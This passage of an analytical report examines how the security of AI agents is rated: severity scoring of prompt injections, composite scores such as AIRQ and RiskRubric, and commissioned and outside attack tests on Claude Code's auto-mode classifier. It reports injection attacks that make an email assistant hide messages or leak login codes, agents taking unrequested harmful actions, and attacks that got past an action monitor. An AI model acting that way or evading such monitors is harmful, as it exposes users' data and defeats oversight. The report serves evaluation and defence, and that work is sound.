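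A test in which four language models relabelled incidents did not change the result, which supports the incident ranking. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project that publishes the list, call the expert ranking robust because of this test, but it provides no evidence that the experts' order is right.

### When permissions change

Suppose testers find two injections that work on the email assistant. The first hides a message from the user. The second makes the assistant collect login codes from the mailbox and, if it can, send them to the attacker. The table gives CVSS 3.1 scores for both injections under two sets of permissions. The hidden message is scored as a low loss of integrity, and the stolen codes as a high loss of confidentiality.

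| What the assistant may do | Hide a message | Leak login codes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and mark mail | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Read, mark and send mail without approval | 5.3 | 7.5 |

A company that has not let the assistant send mail should start by fixing the first injection, while a company that has should start with the second, which involves the login codes. A published Base score assumes the worst configuration, so both companies would see 7.5 for the second injection, and the company that doesn't allow mail would fix the wrong injection first. Environmental metrics can correct this, but only if the company knows what the assistant can reach and takes the time to enter it.

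AIVSS would probably not produce this reversal. Permission to send mail raises the rating for tools, and if the assessor raises it for both injections, their order stays the same. A general rating of the agent's capabilities can't show that the permission makes one attack possible and leaves the other unchanged. But OWASP lets assessors rate the factors separately for each flaw, so a careful assessor could get closer to the right order.

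Publishing a grade for each of a few common permission profiles would be more useful. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" offers a way to choose them. Help Net Security explains that the rule allows an agent working without human approval to have at most two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Removing the third part can turn a serious leak into a harmless one, so a grade is of little use to a buyer unless it states which parts the agent has.

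### When a model assigns the grade

Automatic grading is attractive because there are so many findings to grade. The NVD published 40,009 flaws in 2024, over 38% more than the year before, according to *From Description to Score* (2025), which examines whether language models can assign CVSS metrics from a written description.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) compares CVSS with a model judge on skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. CVSS 4.0 scores were low for two kinds of malicious skill, averaging 1.84 for those that exposed data and 3.57 for those with prompt injection. The model judge nevertheless labelled the data-exposing skills suspicious, which the paper presents as the judge's "irreplaceable value". The disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is correct, though the judge may well be, since a skill can steal data through plain instructions without any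 conventional flaw. A "suspicious" verdict also concerns whether a skill is malicious, not how much harm it would do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, using a second scale.

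Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions, the figure was 2.4%. The scale's strengths are that its levels are defined by concrete consequences and that grades reflect what happened under the agent's actual permissions rather than an imagined worst case. Anthropic says the gap between the two modes held at every severity level it tested, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 7 as the threshold.

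The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, though. Suppose the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, which reverses the comparison. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may be working on riskier systems.

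Anthropic reports no check of the grades against human graders. Random grading errors would not necessarily weaken its conclusion. If the grader caught every serious case but also wrongly raised 2% of milder sessions to 7 or more in both modes, the true shares would be 4.4% in manual mode and 0.4% in auto mode. The gap in percentage points would hardly change, but the ratio would be about 11 instead of 2.6. Errors that differ between modes are more worrying. The grader and the auto-mode classifier may apply similar criteria for danger, in which case the grader would tend to underrate the severity of actions that the classifier let through. People could test for this by grading a sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which was which.

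### What coarse grades are good for

The case for keeping severity grades is that a team with 300 findings needs some way to decide which to address first. Most of Wunder and colleagues' participants found CVSS useful, even though 85% considered it inconsistent. One compared it to democracy, as a flawed system that is still better than the alternatives. A rough sort can also tolerate some disagreement. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, people and models ordered items more similarly than their exact ratings suggested, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.62. If a wrongly graded finding only waits an extra week, the error usually does little harm.

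This defence supports sorting scores into a few broad groups, with a person reviewing the cases near the boundaries, but it doesn't support scoring to a decimal place. OWASP sensibly advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical, but it also says the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because the two scores fall in different bands. A single disputed metric moved the Copilot score by 1.1 points, so a gap of 0.4 shouldn't decide anything on its own, even when it crosses a boundary.

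For agents, three severity grades based on consequences may be enough: harm the user can easily undo, harm that takes an administrator or money to repair, and harm that is irreversible or spreads to other people. For an email assistant, examples would be a misfiled newsletter, a deleted folder that the company has to restore from backup, and a private message forwarded to a stranger. Evaluators should list the permissions each grade assumes and report the attack's success rate separately.

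Using the grades for decisions such as setting insurance prices or automatically blocking a release requires stronger evidence. Several people would have to grade the same agent findings independently from the full logs and publish their agreement for each metric as well as overall. Somebody would then have to follow those findings for a year or more and record attacks and losses, including for the findings graded low. If attackers exploit 2% of high-graded findings and 0.5% of low-graded ones, a study needs about 860 findings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vendors of hosted agents would also have to share their incident records, since they are often the only ones who can see the attacks.

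## Combining findings into a score, grade or rank

By this stage a tester may have success rates for several surfaces, severity grades, and a list of the agent's permissions and safeguards. A composite rating reduces these to one number, letter or rank. Its publisher has to decide which factors to count, how to score and weight each, how to combine them, where to set the boundaries between grades, and how to handle missing evidence.

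The rule for combining scores can alone decide the result. Suppose a publisher scores three of the invented email assistant's controls out of 10, giving 9 for keeping logs, 9 for asking before it deletes mail and 0 for restricting outgoing mail. The average is 6, but a weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest score, gives 0. The average is too generous because neither logs nor deletion prompts stop an attacker from stealing mail. The weakest-link rule is too harsh because it gives an agent with one gap the same score as an agent with three. One compromise is to average the scores but cap the result, for example at 3 if any control scores 0.

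Some publishers base their composite scores on attack tests. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists a score of 98.01 for Claude Fable 5 on resistance to common injections and jailbreaks, where higher is better. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better, and OpenAI's models range from 83 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 316 for GPT-OSS 120B. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which Adversa AI published in June 2026, instead combines judgments about documents, and its public rules are detailed enough to analyze.

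### How AIRQ builds its score

AIRQ covers 100 agents in ten classes, such as coding agents and browser agents. Adversa AI, which sells agent security services, led the project. It says that an automated pipeline uses AI systems to collect public evidence on each agent's default configuration, score it and check the scores, and that people then review whatever the pipeline flags and approve the final list. Adversa AI did not run a common attack test across the agents.

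Each agent gets a score on three axes. Attack surface (A) runs from 1 to 10 and measures how easily an attacker can compromise the agent. It is a weighted average of ten factors, with weights ranging from 7% for output processing to 15% for tool execution. Each factor gets 0 to 4 points plus a penalty of up to 2 for published flaws, and the total is capped at 5. Blast radius (B) also runs from 1 to 10 and measures how much damage a hijacked agent could do, using six factors such as code execution and access to passwords. Defence (D) runs from 0 to 15 and is the sum of the scores for five controls, each scored from 0 to 3.

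Averaging alone would give some dangerous agents a low A. If an agent's only exposed factor were external data, even the maximum score of 5 would give an A of 1.4, because that factor has a weight of 14%. AIRQ therefore sets a floor, so that any agent with the full lethal trifecta gets an A of at least 4.8. It also caps some scores. For example, an agent whose approval system the user can switch off with a single setting gets at most 1 for that control, however detailed the permissions are.

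The composite score is

AIRQ score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5).

When D is 7, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the score is B. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7. Adversa AI chose 7, an average of 1.4 out of 3 per control, because it treats that average as adequate defence. The formula can give scores as high as 17.6, but the agents in the report score between about 1 and 8.

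A second result, the quadrant, does not depend on B. Agents with an A of 5 or more are Fortified Leaders if D is at least 7 and Exposed Giants if D is lower. Agents with a lower A are Tight Operators or Humble Providers.

Readers can check most of this calculation by hand using Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks*, which profiles Anthropic's general assistant. The assistant's six blast-radius factors score 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which gives a B of 3.0 after weighting. The five controls add up to a D of 7. Nine of the ten attack-surface factors score 2 and one scores 1, which gives 3.8 before any penalties, and the trifecta floor raises A to 4.8. The resulting score is 3.0, which matches the published score.

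The label is harder to reproduce. The profile marks the score "Critical", but its commentary calls it "moderate overall risk". Under the published bands, a score from 3 to 4 is "high risk" and only a score below 3 is critical.

### What the risk labels mean

AIRQ's bands run from minimal risk, for scores of 6 or more, down to critical risk. Three invented agents show how they work.

| A | B | D | Score | Label for the score | Quadrant |
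|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 8.0 | Minimal risk | Fortified Leaders |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.38 | Minimal risk | Exposed Giants |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 2.0 | Critical risk | Tight Operators |

The first agent gets the best label, minimal risk, although a B of 8 is critical on AIRQ's separate bands for blast radius. Taking one point off its defences lowers the score by only 8% and leaves the label unchanged, but it moves the agent from the best quadrant to the one that Adversa AI calls the highest priority for fixing. Two people would reach opposite conclusions about the same product if one looked at the label and the other at the quadrant.

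The third agent gets the worst label even though it can do little damage and has adequate defences. Its A of 4 also means it lacks at least one part of the lethal trifecta, since the floor would otherwise have raised A to 4.8.

Adversa AI says the score expresses "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when defence matches exposure. By that definition, a score of 2.0 makes sense for the third agent, which is reasonably safe but can't do much. The labels don't fit this meaning, though. "Critical risk" is a warning to avoid the agent, but a company that only wants its mail sorted has no reason to avoid a limited, well-defended one. Names running from "supports little capability" to "supports a lot" would describe the score better. Adversa AI calls the bands a recommended reading aid, so it could rename them without changing the formula.

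Even with new names, the formula would misrate badly defended agents. B multiplies everything else, so giving an agent more power to do damage always raises its score, even if it has no defences. For example, an agent with the lethal trifecta, an A of 4.8, the maximum B of 10 and a D of 0 scores 50 ÷ 9.8, or 5.1, which AIRQ labels low risk. An organisation would have no good reason to say that this agent supports a large appetite for risk.

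Adversa AI's scoring also puts its own reference points in the wrong order. Adversa AI describes a code-completion tool with no shell, no web access and no ability to write files as close to the minimum risk. Such a tool would have a B of about 1. The highest possible score with a B of 1 is 1.8, so the tool would be labelled critical. An agent at the dangerous end of every axis, with an A and B of 10 and a D of 0, scores 3.3 and gets the milder label of high risk.

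The three axis scores are more useful than the composite. A buyer can read "A 6, B 8, D 7" as a powerful, exposed agent with middling defences, but cannot tell any of this from "8.0, minimal risk".

### Missing evidence and published flaws

A publisher that finds no evidence on a factor can leave the factor out, assume the worst, assume the best, or give a range. AIRQ treats missing evidence differently on each axis.

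For defences, a lack of evidence counts against the vendor. A control can earn 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, for example through published research or open code. Technical documentation from the vendor can earn 2, an inference from the agent's design 1, and no evidence 0. This gives vendors a reason to publish evidence and protects buyers from relying on unverified marketing claims. But a D of 5 can mean either weak defences or strong ones that outsiders cannot inspect.

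The rules are unclear about which closed products this affects. One passage allows 2 points for vendor documentation with technical detail, while another caps closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls at 1. Across five controls, the maximum D is 10 under the first reading and 5 under the second. Since the cut-off is 7, a closed product can reach the best quadrant only under the first reading.

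For attacks, a lack of evidence counts in the agent's favour, because a factor's penalty is zero if nobody has looked for them. The penalty is 0.5 if a published attack exists only in theory, 1.0 if someone has demonstrated it on that agent, 1.5 for a catalogued flaw (a CVE) with a CVSS score below 7, and 2.0 for a more serious flaw or a real incident. The scale does not reduce the penalty for flaws that the vendor has since fixed.

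Suppose two agents have the same design and score 2 on all ten factors, which gives both an A of 4.8 because of the floor. Researchers then study one and report serious flaws in how it handles external data and runs tools. Its scores on those two factors rise from 2 to 4, which raises its A to 5.16. If D is 6, the studied agent moves from Humble Provider to Exposed Giant and looks worse than the other, although both may have the same flaws.

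If D is 7, however, the penalty for published flaws moves the studied agent from Tight Operator to Fortified Leader, the quadrant that Adversa AI calls aspirational. With a D above 7, the penalty would even raise the composite score slightly, because the formula rewards a larger attack surface at that level of defence. This is meant to credit well-defended agents for offering more features. The penalty shouldn't go into the same number as those features, because a known flaw doesn't deserve credit.

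This could easily happen to a real agent. Claude's profile cites flaws or attacks affecting configuration, connections to other agents, user input and tool execution. Respective penalties of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5 would bring A to 5.05 and make Claude a Fortified Leader. Adversa AI evidently applied smaller penalties, perhaps because some of the flaws were in companion software such as the desktop app.

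Adversa AI says it applies the penalty because otherwise an agent whose design already earns the maximum of 4 on a factor would get the same score whether or not anyone had ever broken it. A rating should take confirmed exploitation into account, but the cap of 5 limits how well this one can. A factor that starts at 4 reaches 5 after a single laboratory demonstration and can't rise further if criminals start using the attack.

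Adversa AI also acknowledges this bias in its report, noting that better-studied agents tend to look more vulnerable and advising readers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". That is good advice, but under its scoring method an unexamined agent gets the same zero penalty as one that experts have attacked for months without success. Publishing the research effort beside the score would let readers tell the two cases apart. For an unstudied agent, the publisher could also give A as a range, from no penalty up to the penalties that similar, well-studied agents have received.

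### What the headline results rest on

AIRQ's best-known result is that only 11 of the 100 agents are Fortified Leaders. Another 33 are Tight Operators, 16 are Humble Providers and 40 are Exposed Giants. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* presents the 11% as a pass rate, but AIRQ has no pass mark. The Tight Operators also reach the defence cut-off, so 44 agents have what Adversa AI considers adequate defences. Tight Operators miss the best quadrant, Fortified Leaders, because their attack surface is too small.

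The 11% also depends heavily on the cut-off for A, which is 5 on a ten-point scale. Adversa AI found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents, and its rules give any agent with the trifecta an A of at least 4.8. But 49 agents fall below the cut-off. At most two of them lack the trifecta, so at least 47 are within 0.2 points of the cut-off.

Adversa AI says it derived the cut-off of 5 from the trifecta floor and did not choose it to produce a particular spread of agents. A cut-off at the floor itself, 4.8, would have been just as easy to justify. At least 31 of the 33 Tight Operators would then have been Fortified Leaders, and the headline would have been that at least 42% of agents are both capable and well defended. Adversa AI recognises part of this problem, reporting that several infrastructure tools outscore most Fortified Leaders overall but miss the quadrant "on a technicality",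 because the floor leaves them just under 5.

An agent gets an extra review if A is within 0.3 of the cut-off. The review produces a written note but doesn't change the score, which prevents reviewers from moving agents they favour across the cut-off. The rule is meant for borderline cases but applies to at least 47 agents.

The second headline result is that only 17% of the defence credits, the points that make up D, are publicly verifiable. This is a share of points, not of agents or controls. The other 83% rest on the vendor's documentation or on inference, which doesn't mean that the defences fail. The claim in the report's summary that 83% rest on no public evidence is too strong, because the documentation that earns 2 points includes public trust pages and system cards. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that independent verification means evidence from public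 sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents. A credit can therefore count as verified even if nobody has tried to break the control in the current version.

The share for the whole market may well be lower than 17%. Adversa AI left out agents with too little public security evidence to score, and chose the rest to cover ten product classes. The quadrant percentages describe those 100 agents and would change with a different mix of classes.

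The report also claims that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. Its evidence is the trifecta, which AIRQ counts as present or absent without considering how well the agent resists injection. An agent with all three parts could leak data if an attack succeeded, but only an attack test can show how often attacks succeed. Similarly, the report says sandboxing cuts "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6, but AIRQ ran no common attack test, so that ratio can't be a measured drop in successful attacks.

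Adversa AI reports that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. Some of that 76% would appear whatever the agents did in practice, because an agent that runs tools will usually score higher on code execution, file access and network access, which together make up 55% of the blast radius score.

Adversa AI states that AIRQ is not a penetration test, a certification or a substitute for the buyer's own evaluation. The document review can still help buyers learn which controls are on by default, and the published factor scores let readers dispute individual judgments.

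### RiskRubric's letter grades

RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, gives AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade from A to F. When RiskRubric launched in 2025, the Alliance tested each model with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones, and reviewed the model's documentation. RiskRubric's evidence therefore includes how models behaved, which is mostly missing from AIRQ's. But security counted for only 25% of the grade, which had six parts.

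The alliance announced a second version in June 2026. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, says it will also cover agents and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give models access to tools and data. It will rate agents on carrying out whole tasks. The new version also changes the weights and replaces the vendor's reputation with "excessive agency", which measures whether a system stays within its permitted scope.

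| Part of the grade | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | None |
| Excessive agency | None | 16% |

Replacing reputation in the score is an improvement, because a vendor's track record is a weak predictor of what a particular agent will do. But changing the weights can also reorder products that have not changed. Suppose the total is a weighted average, and security's weight falls from 25% to 20%. Product X scores 90 on security and 70 on everything else, while product Y scores 60 on security and 78 on everything else. X leads by 75.0 to 73.5 under the old weights, but Y leads by 74.4 to 74.0 under the new ones, despite being 30 points behind on security. A buyer worried about prompt injection should therefore use the security score instead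 of the letter grade.

The weights above are only a starting point, since Catteddu says the final scores will include adjustments for the type of system. This is reasonable because models and agents fail in different ways, but it makes a model's B hard to compare with an agent's. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), scores also combine impact, likelihood and attack success rates, which could count ease of attack twice.

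The new version handles uncertainty better than AIRQ does in one respect. Several organisations, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, will run their own scanners under a shared method, and each score will come with a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed. This separates the amount of evidence from the security score, so a thinly tested agent won't look the same as a weak one. However, the number of scanners is a crude measure of confidence. Three scanners that try the same old attacks will miss the same new ones, and the count rises even when a third scanner contradicts the first two. Buyers would learn more from the spread between the scanners' scores.

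### Testing a composite

Publishers can test how much a composite score depends on their own choices by recalculating it with alternatives that a reasonable assessor might have chosen. Claude's AIRQ profile is a convenient example because it gives every factor score.

The simplest test is to change one factor score at a time by one point. Claude's profile allows 41 such changes, excluding the penalties, which it doesn't itemise. Five of them, each lowering one defence control, move Claude from Tight Operator to Humble Provider. Those five and five others take the score below 3, which changes the rating from high to critical risk under the published bands. The 20 changes to the attack-surface factors have no effect because the result stays under the trifecta floor.

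The test also shows that the composite can move in the wrong direction. If Anthropic restricted Claude's network access by default and its score on that factor fell from 2 to 1, B would fall from 3.0 to 2.5. With nothing else changed, the composite would fall too, and Claude would move from high to critical risk despite having become safer. Any composite should go through a check like this before publication, since it takes only a few minutes.

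Adversa AI says it calibrated its weights to current threat data, but also that they express an editorial judgment about which factors matter most. Raising or lowering each blast-radius weight by up to a quarter, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%, puts Claude's B between 2.7 and 3.4. Equal weights give 2.9. Because Claude's defence score is exactly 7, the composite moves by the same amounts. Modest changes to the weights can therefore move it between high and critical risk under the published bands.

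When evidence is missing, a rating should give both a best-case and a worst-case result. Suppose an agent has an A of 6, a B of 8 and a D of 5, and three of its controls got 1 point only because outsiders can't verify them. If all three deserve the full 3 points, D is 11. The agent could therefore be an Exposed Giant with a score of 6.8 or a Fortified Leader with a score of 10.5. If a publisher prints only the lower score, buyers see a number that reflects how little the vendor discloses as much as how secure the agent is.

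Changing one thing at a time misses the combined effect of several errors, so the last step is to vary everything together in a simulation. Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters may give the same agent different scores but doesn't say how often. Suppose each of the five control scores has a 10% chance of being one point too high and a 10% chance of being one point too low, independently of the others. An agent with a published D of 7 would then fall below the cut-off in 28% of simulated reassessments, compared with 6% for a D of 8 and less than 1% for a D of 9. These error rates are invented, but a publisher could measure real ones by having two teams score 20 agents separately. Raters who rely on the same vendor documents may also make the same mistakes, in which case their errors wouldn't be independent and would cancel out less often.

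Ranks are usually less stable than grades. Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* puts all 100 agents in one list by composite score, although it warns that comparing agents from different classes can be a "category error". If the scores were spread evenly between 1 and 8, neighbours would be 0.07 points apart. Changing one of Claude's defence controls by a point would then move its score by 0.21 and its rank by about three places, and changing its network access by a point would move its rank by about seven. The actual scores probably cluster, so some agents would jump much further.

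A scorecard can show the results of these tests in two extra columns, one for the share of simulations in which the agent kept its published grade and one for the range of ranks it held in 90% of them. The publisher should list the changes it allowed, because a simulation that barely varies the weights will make any composite score look stable. If an agent keeps its grade in 95% of simulations, the grade doesn't depend much on one assessor's judgment, though it may still be wrong if the evidence is poor. If an agent keeps its grade in only 60%, the scorecard should list both the published grade and the other grade it received. A buyer choosing between two agents whose ranges overlap should compare their separate scores instead.

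## Comparing vendor-run, commissioned and independent assessments

Adversa AI gives a control full marks only if outsiders can verify it, reasonably treating a vendor's word as weaker evidence. Buyers may similarly put more trust in attack tests labelled "independent", but people use that label both for a test that the vendor ordered, paid for and announced on its own blog, and for one by someone unconnected to the vendor who told it afterwards. The answers to five questions about a test are more informative than the label.

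### Five questions to ask

Assessments differ in who pays for them, who sets the scope, what access the tester has, who controls publication and who sells the remedy. A testing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client. Whoever picks the product version, the entry points and the attacker's budget can decide much of the result before anyone runs an attack. An outsider with an ordinary account can't test a version before its release or see why a filter let something through. A vendor that can withhold bad results can mislead buyers even if the tests themselves were honest. A firm that sells protection for agents gains when agents look unsafe, while a vendor gains when its own agent looks safe.

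The table gives typical answers for six kinds of assessment, though individual contracts differ.

| Assessment | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Tester's access | Who controls publication | Who sells the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor test | Vendor | Vendor | Full | Vendor | Vendor |
| Commissioned test | Vendor | Vendor, or both by agreement | Whatever the vendor grants | Usually the vendor | Vendor, sometimes also the tester |
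| Joint competition | Sponsors, who may include vendors | Organisers and sponsors | Often more than the public has | Organisers and sponsors | Organiser, if it sells testing |
| Certification | Vendor | Certifier writes the rules, vendor picks the product | Product, internal documents and logs | Certifier announces the pass, vendor holds the details | Sometimes the certifier |
| Security firm's scorecard | The firm | The firm | Public documents or the public product | The firm | The firm |
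| Unpaid researcher | Nobody, or the vendor through a later bounty | The researcher | The public product | The researcher | Usually nobody |

An audit is independent, in the strict sense, if the vendor does not control its scope, method or publication. The vendor can still pay for the audit if it gives up that control in the contract. A test is not independent if the vendor may veto the report, even if the vendor paid nothing for it.

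A joint exercise such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena makes it harder for any one vendor to hide a bad result, because rivals and governments also see it. However, its organiser, Gray Swan, both ranks frontier models in public and sells tests to the companies that make them. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers private attack testing and custom challenges built around the client's priorities. Having several rivals as customers probably makes Gray Swan less tempted to favour one, but it may still be tempted to judge them all leniently.

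Government testers have no product to sell and can get deeper access than the public. OpenAI credits CAISI with finding agent vulnerabilities by chaining several exploits. That kind of testing depends on the developer's cooperation.

Unpaid researchers have the most freedom to publish, but a bounty can affect how vendors treat their findings. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds automated attack-testing agents, broke the same part of a Claude Code workflow several times, and Anthropic paid him each time. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that Anthropic treated him well, but that paying per bug lets a vendor treat each bug as isolated when the underlying design is the problem. A reader who counts closed reports could then mistake repeated failures for progress.

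### A commissioned test with no successful attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several subscription plans. A classifier now reviews the agent's actions, which the user previously had to approve. To support the change, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude Code and OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, resist indirect prompt injection.

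Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Trajectory Labs tested both products with their automatic reviewers on and again with no permission checks.

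| Product and model | With automatic review | Without permission checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

With no successes in 720 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if all the runs were independent and 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios were independent of each other. The higher limit is safer to use because runs that share a scenario are rarely independent.

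The 0.09% average in the right-hand column is about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. A fall from two successes to none could easily be chance. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks, but very weak evidence of whether auto mode would catch an attack that got past the model. Anthropic's own browser test is better evidence on that point, because auto mode stopped nearly all the attacks that worked on the less resistant Opus 4.8. Codex's reviewer had more attacks to stop in the Trajectory Labs test, and it cut successes by 69%, from 137 to 42.

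The comparison between the two products is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. With ten runs per scenario, the 42 successful attacks on Codex must have come from at least five scenarios. McNemar's test would find a significant difference between Codex and a Claude model that failed in no scenarios only if Codex failed in six or more, and Anthropic doesn't publish that number. Without permission checks, GPT-5.6 Sol must have failed in at least 14 scenarios, so the gap between the models themselves is very unlikely to be due to chance.

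Anthropic discloses two other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before Anthropic published, which could change Codex's result.

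The choice of attacks could have favoured either company. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, which would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. But Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7, which would make those attacks weaker against Claude than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the five questions, this test falls between a vendor test and an independent audit. Anthropic sells the product, paid for the test, and announced the results alongside a product change. Withholding the scenarios gave real protection against tuning, and Trajectory Labs tested publicly available versions. Anthropic does not say who chose Codex as the comparison or whether Trajectory Labs could have published a bad result.

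### An outside attack on the same feature

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that in three sets of five runs, his own attack against Opus 5 in auto mode had worked 60% to 80% of the time. With only 15 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 40% to 90%, but even 40% would be serious for a default setting. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger describes his results as representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive.

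Anthropic's reply is known only through Rehberger's account. He says the company told him that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative".

Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero because the two tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs reused attacks developed on an older model, while Rehberger developed his attack on the current product, as a determined criminal would.

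The attacks also differed in kind. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with a commenter that the Auto Mode attack isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows malicious instructions from a website. A test limited to prompt injection would have missed it, even with 7,200 scenarios.

Averaging can also hide one strong attack. Suppose Trajectory Labs had added Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in seven of ten runs. Auto mode's attack success rate would have risen from zero to 7 in 730, or just under 1%. That would still look excellent, but an attacker who knew which attack worked would use that one rather than pick from the 73 at random.

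The 4.1% upper limit remains correct for scenarios like the 72 in the test, but Rehberger's result rules out a broader reading of the zero. One such reading is "defeating the lethal trifecta", which a member of Anthropic's team suggested as the announcement's title, in a post Willison quotes. Anthropic was more careful in the announcement itself, writing that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advising users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

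### Finding, fixing and retesting

Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find weaknesses in auto mode and check the fixes. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would block them. The attacks came from three datasets covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

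Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo retested it with attacks new to Anthropic. The new classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

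The results on unseen attacks are the most valuable, because Anthropic could have fixed the attacks shared with it individually without making the classifier better at catching new ones. If the old classifier missed 12 of 100 unseen attacks, the new one would catch six of those 12 and miss about two of the other 88, leaving about eight misses. In that case, most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic could not prepare for.

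Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find where the classifier fails. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't say whether the new classifier blocks more harmless actions, which matters because a classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything.

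All of these figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no rates and concentrates on design problems, such as whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent makes it or only when the agent tries to publish it. Apollo also offers a monitoring product for agents, Watcher, and plans to use lessons from these campaigns to improve it. This commercial interest is a minor concern when Apollo is looking for weaknesses, since it has good reason to find them, but it matters more in the retest, where Apollo was measuring the effect of its own recommendations.

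### How many agents have published tests

Few agents have had much public testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information available at the end of 2025. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. The index found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party tests.

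An agent with a blank entry may still have been tested. Some companies may show results to business customers under confidentiality agreements, and only four of the 30 gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments. The index also covers only tests of the agent, not of the model inside it. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish some safety results, but those results don't cover the finished product.

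Even when an agent has been tested, readers may learn little from the test. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results. More developers invite reports of flaws than publish tests. A bug bounty or disclosure programme covers 18 of the 30 agents.

These counts are almost a year old, and developers have published more since. But Anthropic's August tests covered Claude Code and Codex, which were already among the best-documented agents, so they added no information about the 23 agents that had none from third parties. Smaller vendors may also struggle to find a suitable test. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that many agent security issues still lacked standard benchmarks or methods for attack testing.

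### The AIUC-1 certificate

A certification scheme could give such vendors a standard test to commission. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certification for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

*What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the auditing firm Schellman, describes the AIUC-1 assessment process. The vendor decides which agent to assess, then works with AIUC to find and close gaps in its policies and safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent to see whether it follows injected prompts, leaks data, makes unsafe tool calls or produces harmful or invented answers. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

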